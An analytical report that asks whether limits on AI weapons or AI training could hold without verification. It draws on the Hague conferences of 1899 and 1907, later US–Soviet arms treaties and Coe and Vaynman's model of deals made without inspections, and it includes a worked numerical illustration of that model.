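# Can limits on AI weapons or AI training hold without verification?

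## What is being limited, and what counts as success

In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with artificial intelligence (AI). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

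States have tried limiting other weapons without verification. An arms-limitation agreement is an agreement between states that restricts making, holding, testing or using a weapon or military capability. Some of these agreements include verification machinery, meaning written arrangements for checking compliance, such as declarations of what each side owns, inspections, sensors or a standing inspectorate. Others, such as the Hague declarations of 1899, have none.

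Agreements of either sort are uncommon. The political scientist Jane Vaynman (Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*) counts about 225 since 1713, the year of the earliest she could identify. That comes to roughly seven a decade, and makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count is a generous one, too. It takes in terms that victors imposed on the beaten, such as the Treaty of Versailles, along with demilitarised zones and bans on whole classes of weapon. But she restricts her study to agreements in writing, so it would leave out the Shenzhen understanding, which, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

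### Monitoring, verification, enforcement and trust

In everyday speech, "verification" means everything done to make sure that a state keeps its word. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, a survey of who judges compliance with arms agreements, breaks this into parts. Monitoring is gathering data that bear on an obligation, such as photographs of a missile field or a seismograph's trace. Verification is the judgment by political leaders on whether the other party is complying. Inspectors under the treaties between Washington and Moscow monitored but did not judge compliance. They could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a compliance judgment may need evidence that can't be seen at one site on one day. According to Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019), each government analysed the data for itself,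 and its conclusion was almost always a matter of judgment and sometimes a political one.

Enforcement is what other states do after they find a state in breach, from matching the breach to imposing sanctions or using force. Good monitoring does not guarantee enforcement. In 2003, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but neither had acted by the time Ifft wrote.

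Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, and it can change without any change in what either side can observe. After the Cold War the United States and Russia may have had more confidence in each other's intent to comply, yet both still wanted to monitor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. States also sign agreements with rivals they distrust. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers argued over how much checking to demand in a missile treaty, because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two sides signed three months later. Vaynman thinks the doubt probably helped, because a state that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign, but one that has become unsure may risk a deal with heavy monitoring. On her account, a government can reach an agreement without trusting its rival's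 good character, as long as there is some chance the rival will comply and the government has a way of noticing if it doesn't.

Without a treaty's verification machinery, states can still monitor each other's compliance unilaterally, using their own satellites, spies, newspapers and commercial records. Treaties call the technical part of this "national technical means". The earliest nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, from 1972, relied on it, and data exchanges and on-site inspections came later. Each government also still judges for itself whether the other is complying, as it would if there were inspectors. But it loses cooperative monitoring, which needs the inspected state's consent and help, as with stockpile declarations and on-site inspections.

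That loss affects some states more than others. Ifft asks how a state such as Bolivia could make an informed decision about technical activities in Iran, and notes that many smaller states rely on an international body to decide for them. He mentions a proposal to replace "national technical means" with "national means and methods", on the grounds that every state has access to some sources, many of them open. That is a fair point, but in a treaty with a hundred members and no inspectorate, most governments would still depend on what a few powers chose to tell them. A bargain between the United States and China would be different, because both have satellites and large intelligence services.

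### Limits on use, possession and testing

An agreement's restrictions determine what states must watch for. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, a familiar example of a limit on use, barred states from using poison gas in war but allowed them to make and store it, and several continued to do so. When a state breaks this kind of limit, the victims witness it.

A limit on possession or production covers the weapons a state stores or builds, whether or not it uses them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and forbade them to deploy new ones. A banned missile can sit in storage for years without harming anyone, so the other side has to look for violations.

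A limit on testing leaves existing weapons alone but bans the tests that would show whether a new one works. Nuclear warheads are the standard example. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, prohibits only the explosion itself. Ifft records that the negotiators explicitly discussed preparations for a test and left them legal, in line with the American position. Even clear evidence that a state is preparing to test would not justify requesting an inspection. The United States reasoned that a party might want to be ready to withdraw and test quickly, which is legitimate but would make its neighbours uneasy.

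### What limits on AI would restrict

Proposals to limit AI concern two different things, weapons and training. Limits on AI weapons cover what an armed system may do without a person. The central case is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An example is a drone that flies to an area, picks out a vehicle with its camera and strikes it, rather than sending the picture to an operator and waiting for approval. States could limit the use of these weapons by requiring a person to approve each strike, or limit possession by agreeing not to build or buy them.

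Limits on AI training cover how large or how capable a new model may be. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The full computation is called a training run, and for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, it lasts weeks or months.

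Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Developers do it on specialised chips that carry out many of these operations at once. One example is Nvidia's H200, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes as the company's most advanced chip that China can buy under American licences. Thousands of chips work together in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another.

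A compute threshold is a limit stated as a number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

(Strictly, the last term counts "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic figure for 2023 hardware, would need about 700 years to finish, and ten thousand such chips would need 26 days. That run falls just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act of 2024 and its developer has extra duties. A treaty could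 use the same kind of number as a ceiling.

Counting operations is attractive because a developer can calculate the total before a training run begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. But the total is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed ceiling permits stronger models each year.

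Among the older categories, a ceiling on training most resembles a limit on production, and it shares a difficulty that Ifft raises about biological weapons. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make them, so saying that a country has this capability is less alarming than it sounds. Similarly, any country with enough chips in its data centres could train a model above the ceiling, but owning the chips would not be a breach unless the agreement limited chips as well.

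### Four tests of success

People may mean different things when they call an agreement a success. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims that governments have pursued, often at the same time: disarmament, stability (restricting weapons that favor whoever strikes first) and advantage over a rival. For example, the naval limits between the world wars set a ratio of ten each for Britain and the United States to six for Japan, a better result for the United States than for Japan. Whether a limit made war less likely is harder still to establish, because scholars disagree about what causes wars. This report uses four more modest tests: whether states agreed to the limit, whether they obeyed it, whether it stopped something they would otherwise have done, and whether it lasted.

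States can agree to limits without a treaty by making what diplomats call politically binding commitments, which are easier to negotiate and need no vote in a parliament. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for sea-launched cruise missiles in 1991 because they wanted some predictability without a long-term legal constraint. Ifft suggests that "parallel unilateral statements" would be a more honest name.

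Obedience also needs a standard, because some lapses occur under almost every agreement. A state may file a declaration late, or a commander may misunderstand the rules. Ifft distinguishes these lapses from violations that matter mainly because politicians and newspapers take them up, and from militarily significant violations, which could alter the balance between the parties. According to Podvig and Woolf, American and Soviet negotiators designed their checks to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond. A limit therefore fails the test of obedience when a party breaks it in a way that changes what its forces can do.

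Compliance alone can be a misleading measure of success, because states choose which treaties to sign. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument against scholars who had found that states mostly keep their agreements and that enforcement has little to do with it. It compares states to a school orchestra, which may play few wrong notes even after it stops rehearsing if it switches to easier music. The paper focuses on a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper cooperation is harder to sustain. In the paper's model of two states cutting tariffs, a cut of 5 percent holds if each side expects two rounds of retaliation for cheating, but even the threat of a permanent end to cooperation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.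 If arms agreements behave at all similarly, the fact that many shallow limits held without inspections is weak evidence that a demanding one would.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a limit that both sides obeyed but that changed very little. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade, without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin had already said that Russia planned to go down to 1,500. Six months after Bush's announcement, they signed a treaty with a limit of 1,700 to 2,200. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002) presented it as codifying reductions that both presidents had announced. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, both sides carried out the treaty smoothly and skipped some of the planned consultations because they had little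 to discuss. The treaty had no provisions of its own for assessing compliance. The Bush administration had argued against them, citing better relations with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. Still, the treaty is a poor example of an unverified agreement, because inspections under an older treaty, START I, continued until 2009.

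A compute threshold could turn out the same way. If governments set it above the compute needed for any planned training run, every developer would comply.

The third test is the hardest to apply because it requires estimating what states would have done if nobody had signed. Downs and colleagues base that estimate on the position when states signed or on the trend beforehand, and concede that either method is crude. A crude estimate is sometimes enough, as with the interim agreement of 1972, which froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The INF Treaty is harder to judge. It eliminated weapons that both sides had deployed and paid for, which looks like depth, but Podvig and Woolf report that most experts think relations had already improved and that the treaty was a result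 of the change. Some of those missiles might therefore have been removed without the treaty.

A limit fails the fourth test, duration, when a party abandons it in order to do what it forbade. The Moscow Treaty lapsed in February 2011, nearly two years before the deadline for its cuts, but it would be odd to count that as a collapse, because a new treaty with its own limits replaced it. Years of compliance are weak evidence that a limit can last until some state could build the forbidden thing and would gain by doing so.

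## The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907

Governments first tried to negotiate a general limit on armaments at The Hague in 1899. Delegates from 26 states rejected a freeze on armies, navies and military budgets, but they adopted limits on the use of bombs dropped from balloons, shells filled with gas, and bullets that expand in the body. The agreements provided for no inspectors or penalties. In the First World War, aircraft bombed cities and both sides used gas. Later writers have often concluded that the Hague limits failed because they lacked verification.

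### The Russian freeze

On 24 August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, gave the ambassadors in St Petersburg a proposal from Tsar Nicholas II for a conference on halting the growth of armaments. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908), which draws on the official record, traces the idea to three Russian ministers who were looking that summer for a way to avoid replacing the army's old artillery with an expensive new type. Austria-Hungary was already re-equipping, as Best notes in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, and Russia would have had to match it while also paying for new industries and railways. According to EBSCO, the finance minister thought a ten-year halt would bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. Best also credits the Tsar with some idealism. Nicholas had seen a book by the railway magnate Ivan Bloch, who argued that new technology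 was making war pointless. But other governments mostly asked what Russia stood to gain.

Colonel Gilinsky, the Russian military delegate, presented the terms in June 1899. Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, printed them in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*. No state would increase its peacetime troop numbers or its military budget for five years. Colonial troops were exempt, and Gilinsky wanted Russia's garrisons in Central Asia and on the Amur to count as colonial. For three years each government would also hold its naval budget to a total fixed beforehand, and publish the tonnage of warships it planned to build, the size of its crews and its spending on coastal fortifications.

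Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, who chaired the committee, opened the debate by asking how the numbers should be "fixed and verified", but the discussion that followed was almost entirely about how to set them.

Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, the German military delegate, replied on 27 June. He denied that taxes were crushing the Germans and said they were growing richer every year and regarded military service as a patriotic duty. His technical objection, which was harder to answer, was that an army's strength depends not only on the number of men in barracks but also on how long they serve, how often the reserves drill, where the fortresses stand and how fast the railways can carry troops to the frontier. A state could keep to its permitted number and still become more dangerous by building a new railway, and its neighbours would then need some way to restore the balance. He also did not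 see how to treat colonial troops stationed close enough to join a European war. Finally, a German law already in force required the army to grow until 1902 or 1903, so Germany could not have held its numbers steady for even two years in a row.

Gilinsky answered that a country with good railways could manage with a smaller army, and that the delegates could look for a formula that would satisfy most states, if not all, but nobody produced one. The Spectator reported that Schwarzhoff's speech had stunned the delegates and that the project was understood to be dead already. All the members of a committee of military experts except Gilinsky then agreed that it would be very difficult to fix troop numbers without regulating the other elements of defence, and no less difficult to regulate those.

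The naval part of the proposal also failed. Many parliaments voted money every year and shared control of the budget with ministers, so ministers could not commit to three years of spending on their own. Some delegates also thought the plan could lead states to build more ships than they would have without an agreement, because a government that had to commit itself for three years without knowing its rivals' figures might name a very large one to be safe. On 21 July the conference adopted a resolution that called a limit on military spending greatly desirable and left the subject for governments to study.

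The delegates came closer to discussing secret cheating when they debated infantry rifles. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands proposed that every army keep its existing type of rifle for five years. Armies could still make improvements, and those with inferior rifles could adopt any type already in use. He put the cost of re-equipping 500,000 infantrymen at $15 million, at three rifles per man. General Sir John Ardagh of Britain objected that a state could make a new rifle in its own arsenals and hand it out only when war began. The Russians replied that good faith and public opinion would prevent this, and Poortugael had already said there was "no better watchman than the nations' honor". Best considers this exchange the first discussion of inspection and verification in arms control.

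Schwarzhoff thought Ardagh was worrying about the wrong problem. He said that even governments acting in good faith would disagree about when an improved rifle became a new one. Ten states voted for the proposal, and Germany, Italy and Britain voted against it. The United States, France and several others abstained. When the proposal reached the larger commission, most of the abstainers joined the opposition and it lapsed.

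### The three declarations

What the conference did adopt were three "declarations", which here means short treaties.

The first declaration prohibited launching projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. A subcommission had at first voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier, a United States artillery officer, then argued for a time limit. He reasoned that the balloons of 1899 could not be steered and carried little, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike without deciding a battle. A better machine might one day strike at the critical point of a battle and shorten a war, and he did not want to give it up before anyone knew what it could do. Gilinsky sought a ten-year limit, but the conference unanimously accepted five years. Britain never ratified the declaration.

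In the second declaration, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties renounced "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (text from the International Committee of the Red Cross). This ban had no end date. The word "sole" was included because ordinary explosives also give off harmful fumes, and an Austro-Hungarian delegate had feared that a looser text would outlaw every shell.

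Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the gas declaration at every stage. He said no gas shell was in practical use, so nobody could know whether one would be decisive or cause needless injury. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous, but now used both without scruple. He also thought it illogical to worry about suffocating men with gas when a navy was free to torpedo an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred sailors. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not persuaded. He wrote in his diary that torpedoes struck only naval forces, whereas gas shells might kill many women and children in a town, but he still deferred to his experts.

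The American delegation's instructions had expressed a more general doubt about whether an agreement of this kind would have any effect, given the temptations of a war. Britain had made its vote conditional on unanimity, so it refused along with the United States, while every other state signed.

The third declaration, also without an end date, banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, such as those whose hard jacket has cuts in it or doesn't cover the whole core. This described the dum-dum, which Britain made at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta. A modern rifle bullet has a soft lead core covered by a hard metal jacket, and tends to pass straight through flesh. If the tip is bare, the lead spreads on impact and makes a wider wound.

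Ardagh's defence was that the fully jacketed bullet did not stop people. He said that in a recent campaign in India, a man hit five times had walked a considerable distance to a British hospital to have his wounds dressed. Ardagh argued that a European soldier with one small wound would retire to an ambulance, but a "savage" would keep charging and cut off your head before you could explain that he was violating the conference's decisions. Arthur Raffalovich of Russia replied that both enemies were men and deserved the same treatment.

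Crozier complained instead that the text banned a method of construction rather than an effect. He proposed banning any bullet that wounded more cruelly than necessary to put a man out of action. Otherwise, he warned, designers would find ways around the text, for instance with a fully jacketed bullet that turned end over end inside the body. Opponents thought his wording too vague to be worth anything. The original text passed by 22 votes to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

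### Whom the declarations bound

Each declaration applied only in a war between parties to it, and stopped applying once a state that was not a party joined either side. Lawyers call this a general participation clause. If France and Germany, which had both accepted the gas declaration, went to war, neither could fire gas shells at the other. If the United States, which had not accepted it, then joined France's side, the declaration would no longer bind anyone, and France and Germany could fire gas shells at each other too. The clause meant that no state had to observe limits that one of its enemies was free to ignore, but it also meant that a single non-party joining a war between large coalitions could release every state in it from the limits.

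It also meant that the bullet declaration would never have covered the wars Ardagh was worried about. At a private meeting in a hotel on 8 July, Jonkheer van Karnebeek of the Netherlands told the British delegates that nothing in the proposal would stop Britain from using any bullet it liked against people who had not signed. Lord Pauncefote, the head of the delegation, still refused, because the text condemned a projectile that British experts considered no crueller than necessary. Britain therefore rejected a limit that would not have restricted its colonial campaigns, at least partly because of the implied insult.

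The declarations assigned nobody to investigate complaints, and a state could legally withdraw by giving a year's notice. The same conference did create a procedure for establishing disputed facts, the international commission of inquiry. Best recounts how Britain and Russia used one after the Russian fleet, on its way to fight Japan, fired on fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for torpedo boats. But using a commission was voluntary, the procedure excluded matters of honour or vital interest, and nobody linked it to the declarations.

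### The second conference

By 1907 Russia no longer wanted to discuss a freeze. It had lost a war with Japan and had to rebuild its forces, and it left arms limits off the programme for the second conference. A cable from St Petersburg in the New Zealand Herald's *The Hague Conference* (1907) described Russian officials organising opposition to a British proposal on arms limits. Some Russian newspapers said Germany made such limits impossible.

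Britain and the United States reserved the right to raise the matter anyway. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Japan and Russia announced that they would not discuss it. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, said that nobody had offered a practical solution. According to Duerr's opinion article on the history of arms control, the German government argued that international law had to develop further first, that arms control was impossible for practical reasons such as the lack of verification mechanisms, and that merely debating it might set off new conflicts.

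It is hard to tell how much verification mattered to Berlin. Hull, who wrote a year after the conference and worked from its papers, does not mention it among Germany's reasons. The evidence for other motives is better. Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote in a memo of 1899 that in practice he would rely only on God and his "sharp sword". Bülow recalled in his memoirs that he never considered sacrificing his country's security for "the hypocritical assurances by our enemies". A former chancellor's memoirs are weak evidence of what he thought in office, and someone who expects hypocrisy could have a sincere interest in verification. But Germany had been building a battle fleet since 1898, and Britain had the largest navy in the world, so a naval freeze would have preserved the British lead even with perfect verification. The conference record also does not show Germany offering to accept a limit if someone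 found a way to verify it.

The short debate on armaments finally took place on 17 August. Sir Edward Fry of Britain told the delegates that annual military spending by the European powers, the United States and Japan had risen from £251 million in 1898 to more than £320 million in 1906. He offered to send Britain's yearly plans for new warships, with their cost, to any government that would do the same. Under this offer, governments would have exchanged information without limiting their arms, though Fry hoped that limits would follow. The conference then passed by acclamation a resolution that only repeated that governments should study the question seriously. The delegates also applauded a reading of the treaty in which Argentina and Chile had agreed to mutual disarmament five years earlier.

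Britain accepted both the gas and bullet declarations in 1907, and Portugal accepted the one on bullets. That left the United States as the only state from the 1899 conference still refusing. Britain's note of accession on gas, dated 30 August and published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1907), used an English version that omitted the word "sole".

The balloon declaration had expired by 1907, and aircraft had improved a great deal since 1899. During the conference, delegates heard of a German airship that could be steered at thirty miles an hour, and of a French one, *La Patrie*, that had carried the prime minister around Paris for two hours. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years, and Britain had this extended to the end of a third peace conference. Twenty-nine states voted in favour. Germany, France, Russia, Argentina, Spain, Montenegro, Persia and Romania voted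 against. France argued that the rules already protecting undefended towns from bombardment were enough. Japan was one of seven states that abstained, explaining that it saw little use in binding itself towards some powers while others kept developing air warfare. Austria-Hungary and Italy did not vote against the ban, but neither ratified it, which left Britain, the United States and China as the only major powers that did.

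### The declarations at war

The declaration against bombing from the air did not bind France, Germany or Russia, which had not joined it. Britain had ratified it, but the general participation clause released Britain too. German airships bombed Liège in August 1914, and a German aeroplane attacked Paris later that month. British naval pilots bombed airship sheds in Germany that autumn, and German airships raided English towns from January 1915. These attacks did not violate the declaration. States had first agreed to the ban when they had little ability to bomb from the air, and most of the great powers declined to renew it after that changed.

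The gas declaration, by contrast, was in force. Every state fighting in April 1915 had accepted it, and the United States had not yet entered the war. On 22 April, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops released roughly 150 tonnes of chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders, and the wind carried it onto the French lines. The soldiers there fled or suffocated, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the front.

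Germany's defenders could argue that this was lawful, because the declaration covered projectiles and a cylinder dug into a trench is not one. In October 1914 the German army had fired shells that contained both an irritant chemical and shrapnel, so spreading gas was not their sole object. Germany also accused France of using gas first, since French troops had tried tear-gas grenades early in the war.

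The argument about cylinders fails because the declaration was not the only relevant rule. Article 23(a) of the Hague regulations on land warfare, adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, forbade poison and poisoned weapons regardless of how the poison reached its victim. A legal note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the declaration as one application of that older customary rule. A state could therefore satisfy the wording of the declaration and still violate the law. The dispute over cylinders soon mattered less, because Britain released chlorine from its own cylinders at Loos in September 1915, and from 1916 both sides fired shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration plainly covered. The Geneva Protocol later covered gas however an army delivered it.

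The bullet declaration has the most favourable record, but also the least clear. Disputes over the facts began almost at once. In October 1899, two weeks into Britain's war with the Boer republics of South Africa, the MP John Dillon asked whether British troops were using the hollow-pointed bullets that the conference had condemned. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister denied it and said he had shown Dillon a sample, but Dillon replied that the sample was hollow.

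No major army made expanding bullets its standard rifle ammunition in the First World War, but each side accused the other of using them. Duerr reproduces a wartime postcard on which Germans accused the French of firing "infamous" dum-dums. Some soldiers did cut the tips off their bullets, but surgeons could not always tell which kind of bullet had caused a wound, because a fast, fully jacketed bullet can also tear a large one, especially if it hits bone or tumbles.

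Crozier's warning also came true. The Mark VII bullet, which Britain introduced in 1910 and fired throughout the war, had a complete jacket, but its tip contained a light filler such as aluminium. This left the weight towards the back, so the bullet tended to turn over when it struck flesh. Britain had given up the forbidden design but kept much of the stopping power that Ardagh wanted. States largely obeyed the limit, but it is less clear how much suffering it prevented.

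### Did the limits fail for want of verification?

The usual lesson from this history is that law needs inspectors. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, draws it from the bullet declaration. In her account, colonial powers exploited the declaration's loopholes, and weak enforcement undermined compliance. She concludes that rules for new weapons, including AI weapons, need credible verification and must apply in every kind of war.

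Her second requirement fits the evidence better than her first. The parties had written the declaration to cover only wars among themselves, so colonial wars fell outside it, and an inspector who found dum-dums in a British depot in India would not have found a violation.

Lack of verification is an even weaker explanation for the failure of the limits on gas and bombing. The chlorine attack on French troops at Ypres and the airship bombing of Liège were both obvious without inspectors. A German deserter had even described the gas cylinders to the French about a week before the Ypres attack, and Allied commanders did little about it. The Allies lacked a response that Germany feared enough to hold back, which is a problem of enforcement.

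Inspections probably would not have exposed Germany's preparations for gas warfare much earlier. The declaration restricted only use, so any state could legally develop and store gas. Germany's large chemical industry made chlorine for civilian purposes, and the army worked out how to release it from cylinders during the winter of 1914–15, when no foreign inspector could have visited. A neutral commission might have helped with a smaller matter by examining captured ammunition to establish which accusations about bullets were true. False accusations can also wreck a limit, because they give the other side an excuse to stop complying.

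The proposed freeze on armies and budgets best supports the usual lesson that limits need verification. A state could quietly add a regiment, whereas a gas attack or a bombing would be obvious to its victims. Ardagh's hidden rifles show how a state might have cheated, and a finance ministry could have entered the cost of a strategic railway under civilian transport. The size of the German army was set by published law, which the Reichstag debated, while the Tsar, as Hull remarks, could enlarge his forces without any parliamentary check. Germany would therefore have had the most difficulty monitoring Russia, the country that proposed the freeze. A promise backed only by national honour gave little assurance, so even a government that wanted a freeze had reason to hesitate.

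The delegates of 1899 had hardly reached the problem of verification when they gave up. Schwarzhoff's main objection would have stood even if every government had opened its barracks and accounts to inspection, because an exact count of soldiers would not have shown how many soldiers a railway or a fortress was worth. Best also blames this difficulty of comparing unlike forces for the collapse of later schemes for all-round reductions.

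The votes on new weapons suggest a simpler obstacle: the powerful states did not want limits on anything they expected to need. On a proposal to ban automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted, Russia was the only great power in favour. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Britain, Italy and the United States voted against, and France and Japan abstained. Trabucco herself observes that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The balloon declaration lapsed openly, and this pattern explains its end much better than a shortage of inspectors does.

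A freeze on armies would have needed verification to last, but verification could not have produced one in 1899. Schwarzhoff had just told the conference that the German army would keep growing on schedule, and inspectors able to count every soldier in Europe that summer would have confirmed it.

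## When a deal can hold without inspections

Most of the great powers at The Hague did not want the proposed limits. But rivals also fail to limit arms races that both would rather avoid. Governments spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, and when two states match each other's purchases, both may end up poorer and no safer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why such states don't negotiate the outcome that the race would produce anyway and save the money they would spend on it.

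Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why states fail to agree on arms limits, can't be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race. Yet states often refuse. Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to explain why, and to find the conditions under which two states can do without inspectors altogether.

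### The watcher and the builder

The model has two states that bargain repeatedly over a set of disputed issues, such as a border. One of them, the builder, could try to acquire a new weapon. The other, the watcher, would like to prevent that. (In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results survive.) Each period runs as follows:

1. The watcher either offers a settlement of the disputed issues for that period or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining. The action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these as equivalent, because the watcher pays a price for each and uses each to preserve its power.
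2. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, the builder decides whether to pay for an attempt at arming. An attempt may fail, in which case the builder can pay to try again in the next period.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it, since the builder wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, the watcher may still detect it. Inspectors make detection likelier than satellites and spies can alone.

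Without an agreement, the builder arms, because the watcher will have to offer it more once it is stronger. The watcher either accepts the buildup or starts a conflict. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which arming would not be worthwhile for the builder, since no agreement is needed to prevent it.

The builder also keeps inspectors out, even though the watcher already knows it is arming. It does this to hide information that would help the watcher in a conflict, such as where the builder's forces are weak. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that American officials wrongly took Iraq's refusals as evidence of cheating before the 2003 war.

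### The condition for a closed deal

In an agreement, the builder promises not to arm and the watcher rewards it with better offers. If the watcher detects cheating, both go back to behaving as they would have without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal if the watcher relies only on unilateral monitoring. They prove that a closed deal is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

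The symbols have these meanings:

- δ (delta) measures patience. If δ is 0.95, a benefit that arrives next period is worth 95 percent as much as the same benefit now.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that an attempt at arming succeeds within one period. A short breakout time, meaning a short wait between starting to cheat and gaining a useful military advantage, corresponds to a high λ.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
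- S is the value that the deal saves by sparing both states the cost of arming or conflict. It is also the largest reward the watcher can afford to give, because beyond that point the watcher would do better without a deal.
- k is the cost to the builder of one period's attempt.
- W is what the builder can expect once it has the new weapon, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses first. The difference, W − V, is the gain from succeeding.

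The right-hand side is the builder's temptation to cheat. It equals the gain from success, discounted because it comes a period later, times the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the builder's expected loss from cheating. The builder loses the reward S if the attempt succeeds and so becomes public (probability λ), or if it fails and the watcher detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). When the expected loss is at least as large as the temptation, the builder does at least as well by complying, whatever its intentions towards the watcher.

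### A worked illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that the disputed issues are worth 1 unit per period and δ is 0.95, so the whole future stream is worth 20 units today. A conflict would destroy 2 of those units and leave 12 for the watcher and 6 for the builder. With the new weapon, the builder could expect 14 instead of 6. Each attempt costs the builder 0.2. This gives S = 2, k = 0.2 and W − V = 8.

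If λ is 0.10, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 8 = 0.56. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90τ) × 2, which reaches 0.56 when τ is about 0.22, so the watcher needs about a 22 percent chance per period of noticing an unfinished programme. The table repeats the calculation for faster programmes. Its last column assumes the watcher has exactly the required chance of detection and gives the odds for a builder that keeps trying until it either succeeds or is detected.

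| Chance of success per period (λ) | Average periods until success | Detection chance needed per period (τ) | Chance of success before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.22 | 34% |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.41 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.62 | 29% |

Halving the breakout time nearly triples the detection chance that the watcher needs, but detection can still be far from certain. In all three cases, the deal holds even though a builder who kept cheating would succeed about three times in ten, because that chance isn't worth the risk of losing the reward.

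If λ rises to 0.30, however, the deal fails even if the watcher detects every attempt. The temptation is then 2.08 and the expected loss only 1.90, because the builder is too likely to finish before the watcher can respond.

Coe and Vaynman apply the same reasoning to real weapons. A country with advanced nuclear technology needs closer watching than one without it, because a secret bomb programme there would probably succeed sooner. Large warships are easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar military value, because a battleship is huge and looks nothing like a civilian ship.

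They also argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. The higher limit does reduce the temptation to cheat, but a ban can make cheating easier to detect, because a single confirmed weapon proves a breach. With a limit of a hundred, monitors have to count the weapons.

### What inspectors reveal

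When satellites and spies don't give the monitoring state a high enough chance of detecting violations, the two states can try what Coe and Vaynman call an open deal, which adds cooperative monitoring. But inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Access good enough to prove compliance may therefore weaken the state that grants it, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

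In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which saw inspections as a cover for spying, offered three. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept, rather than technical findings. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

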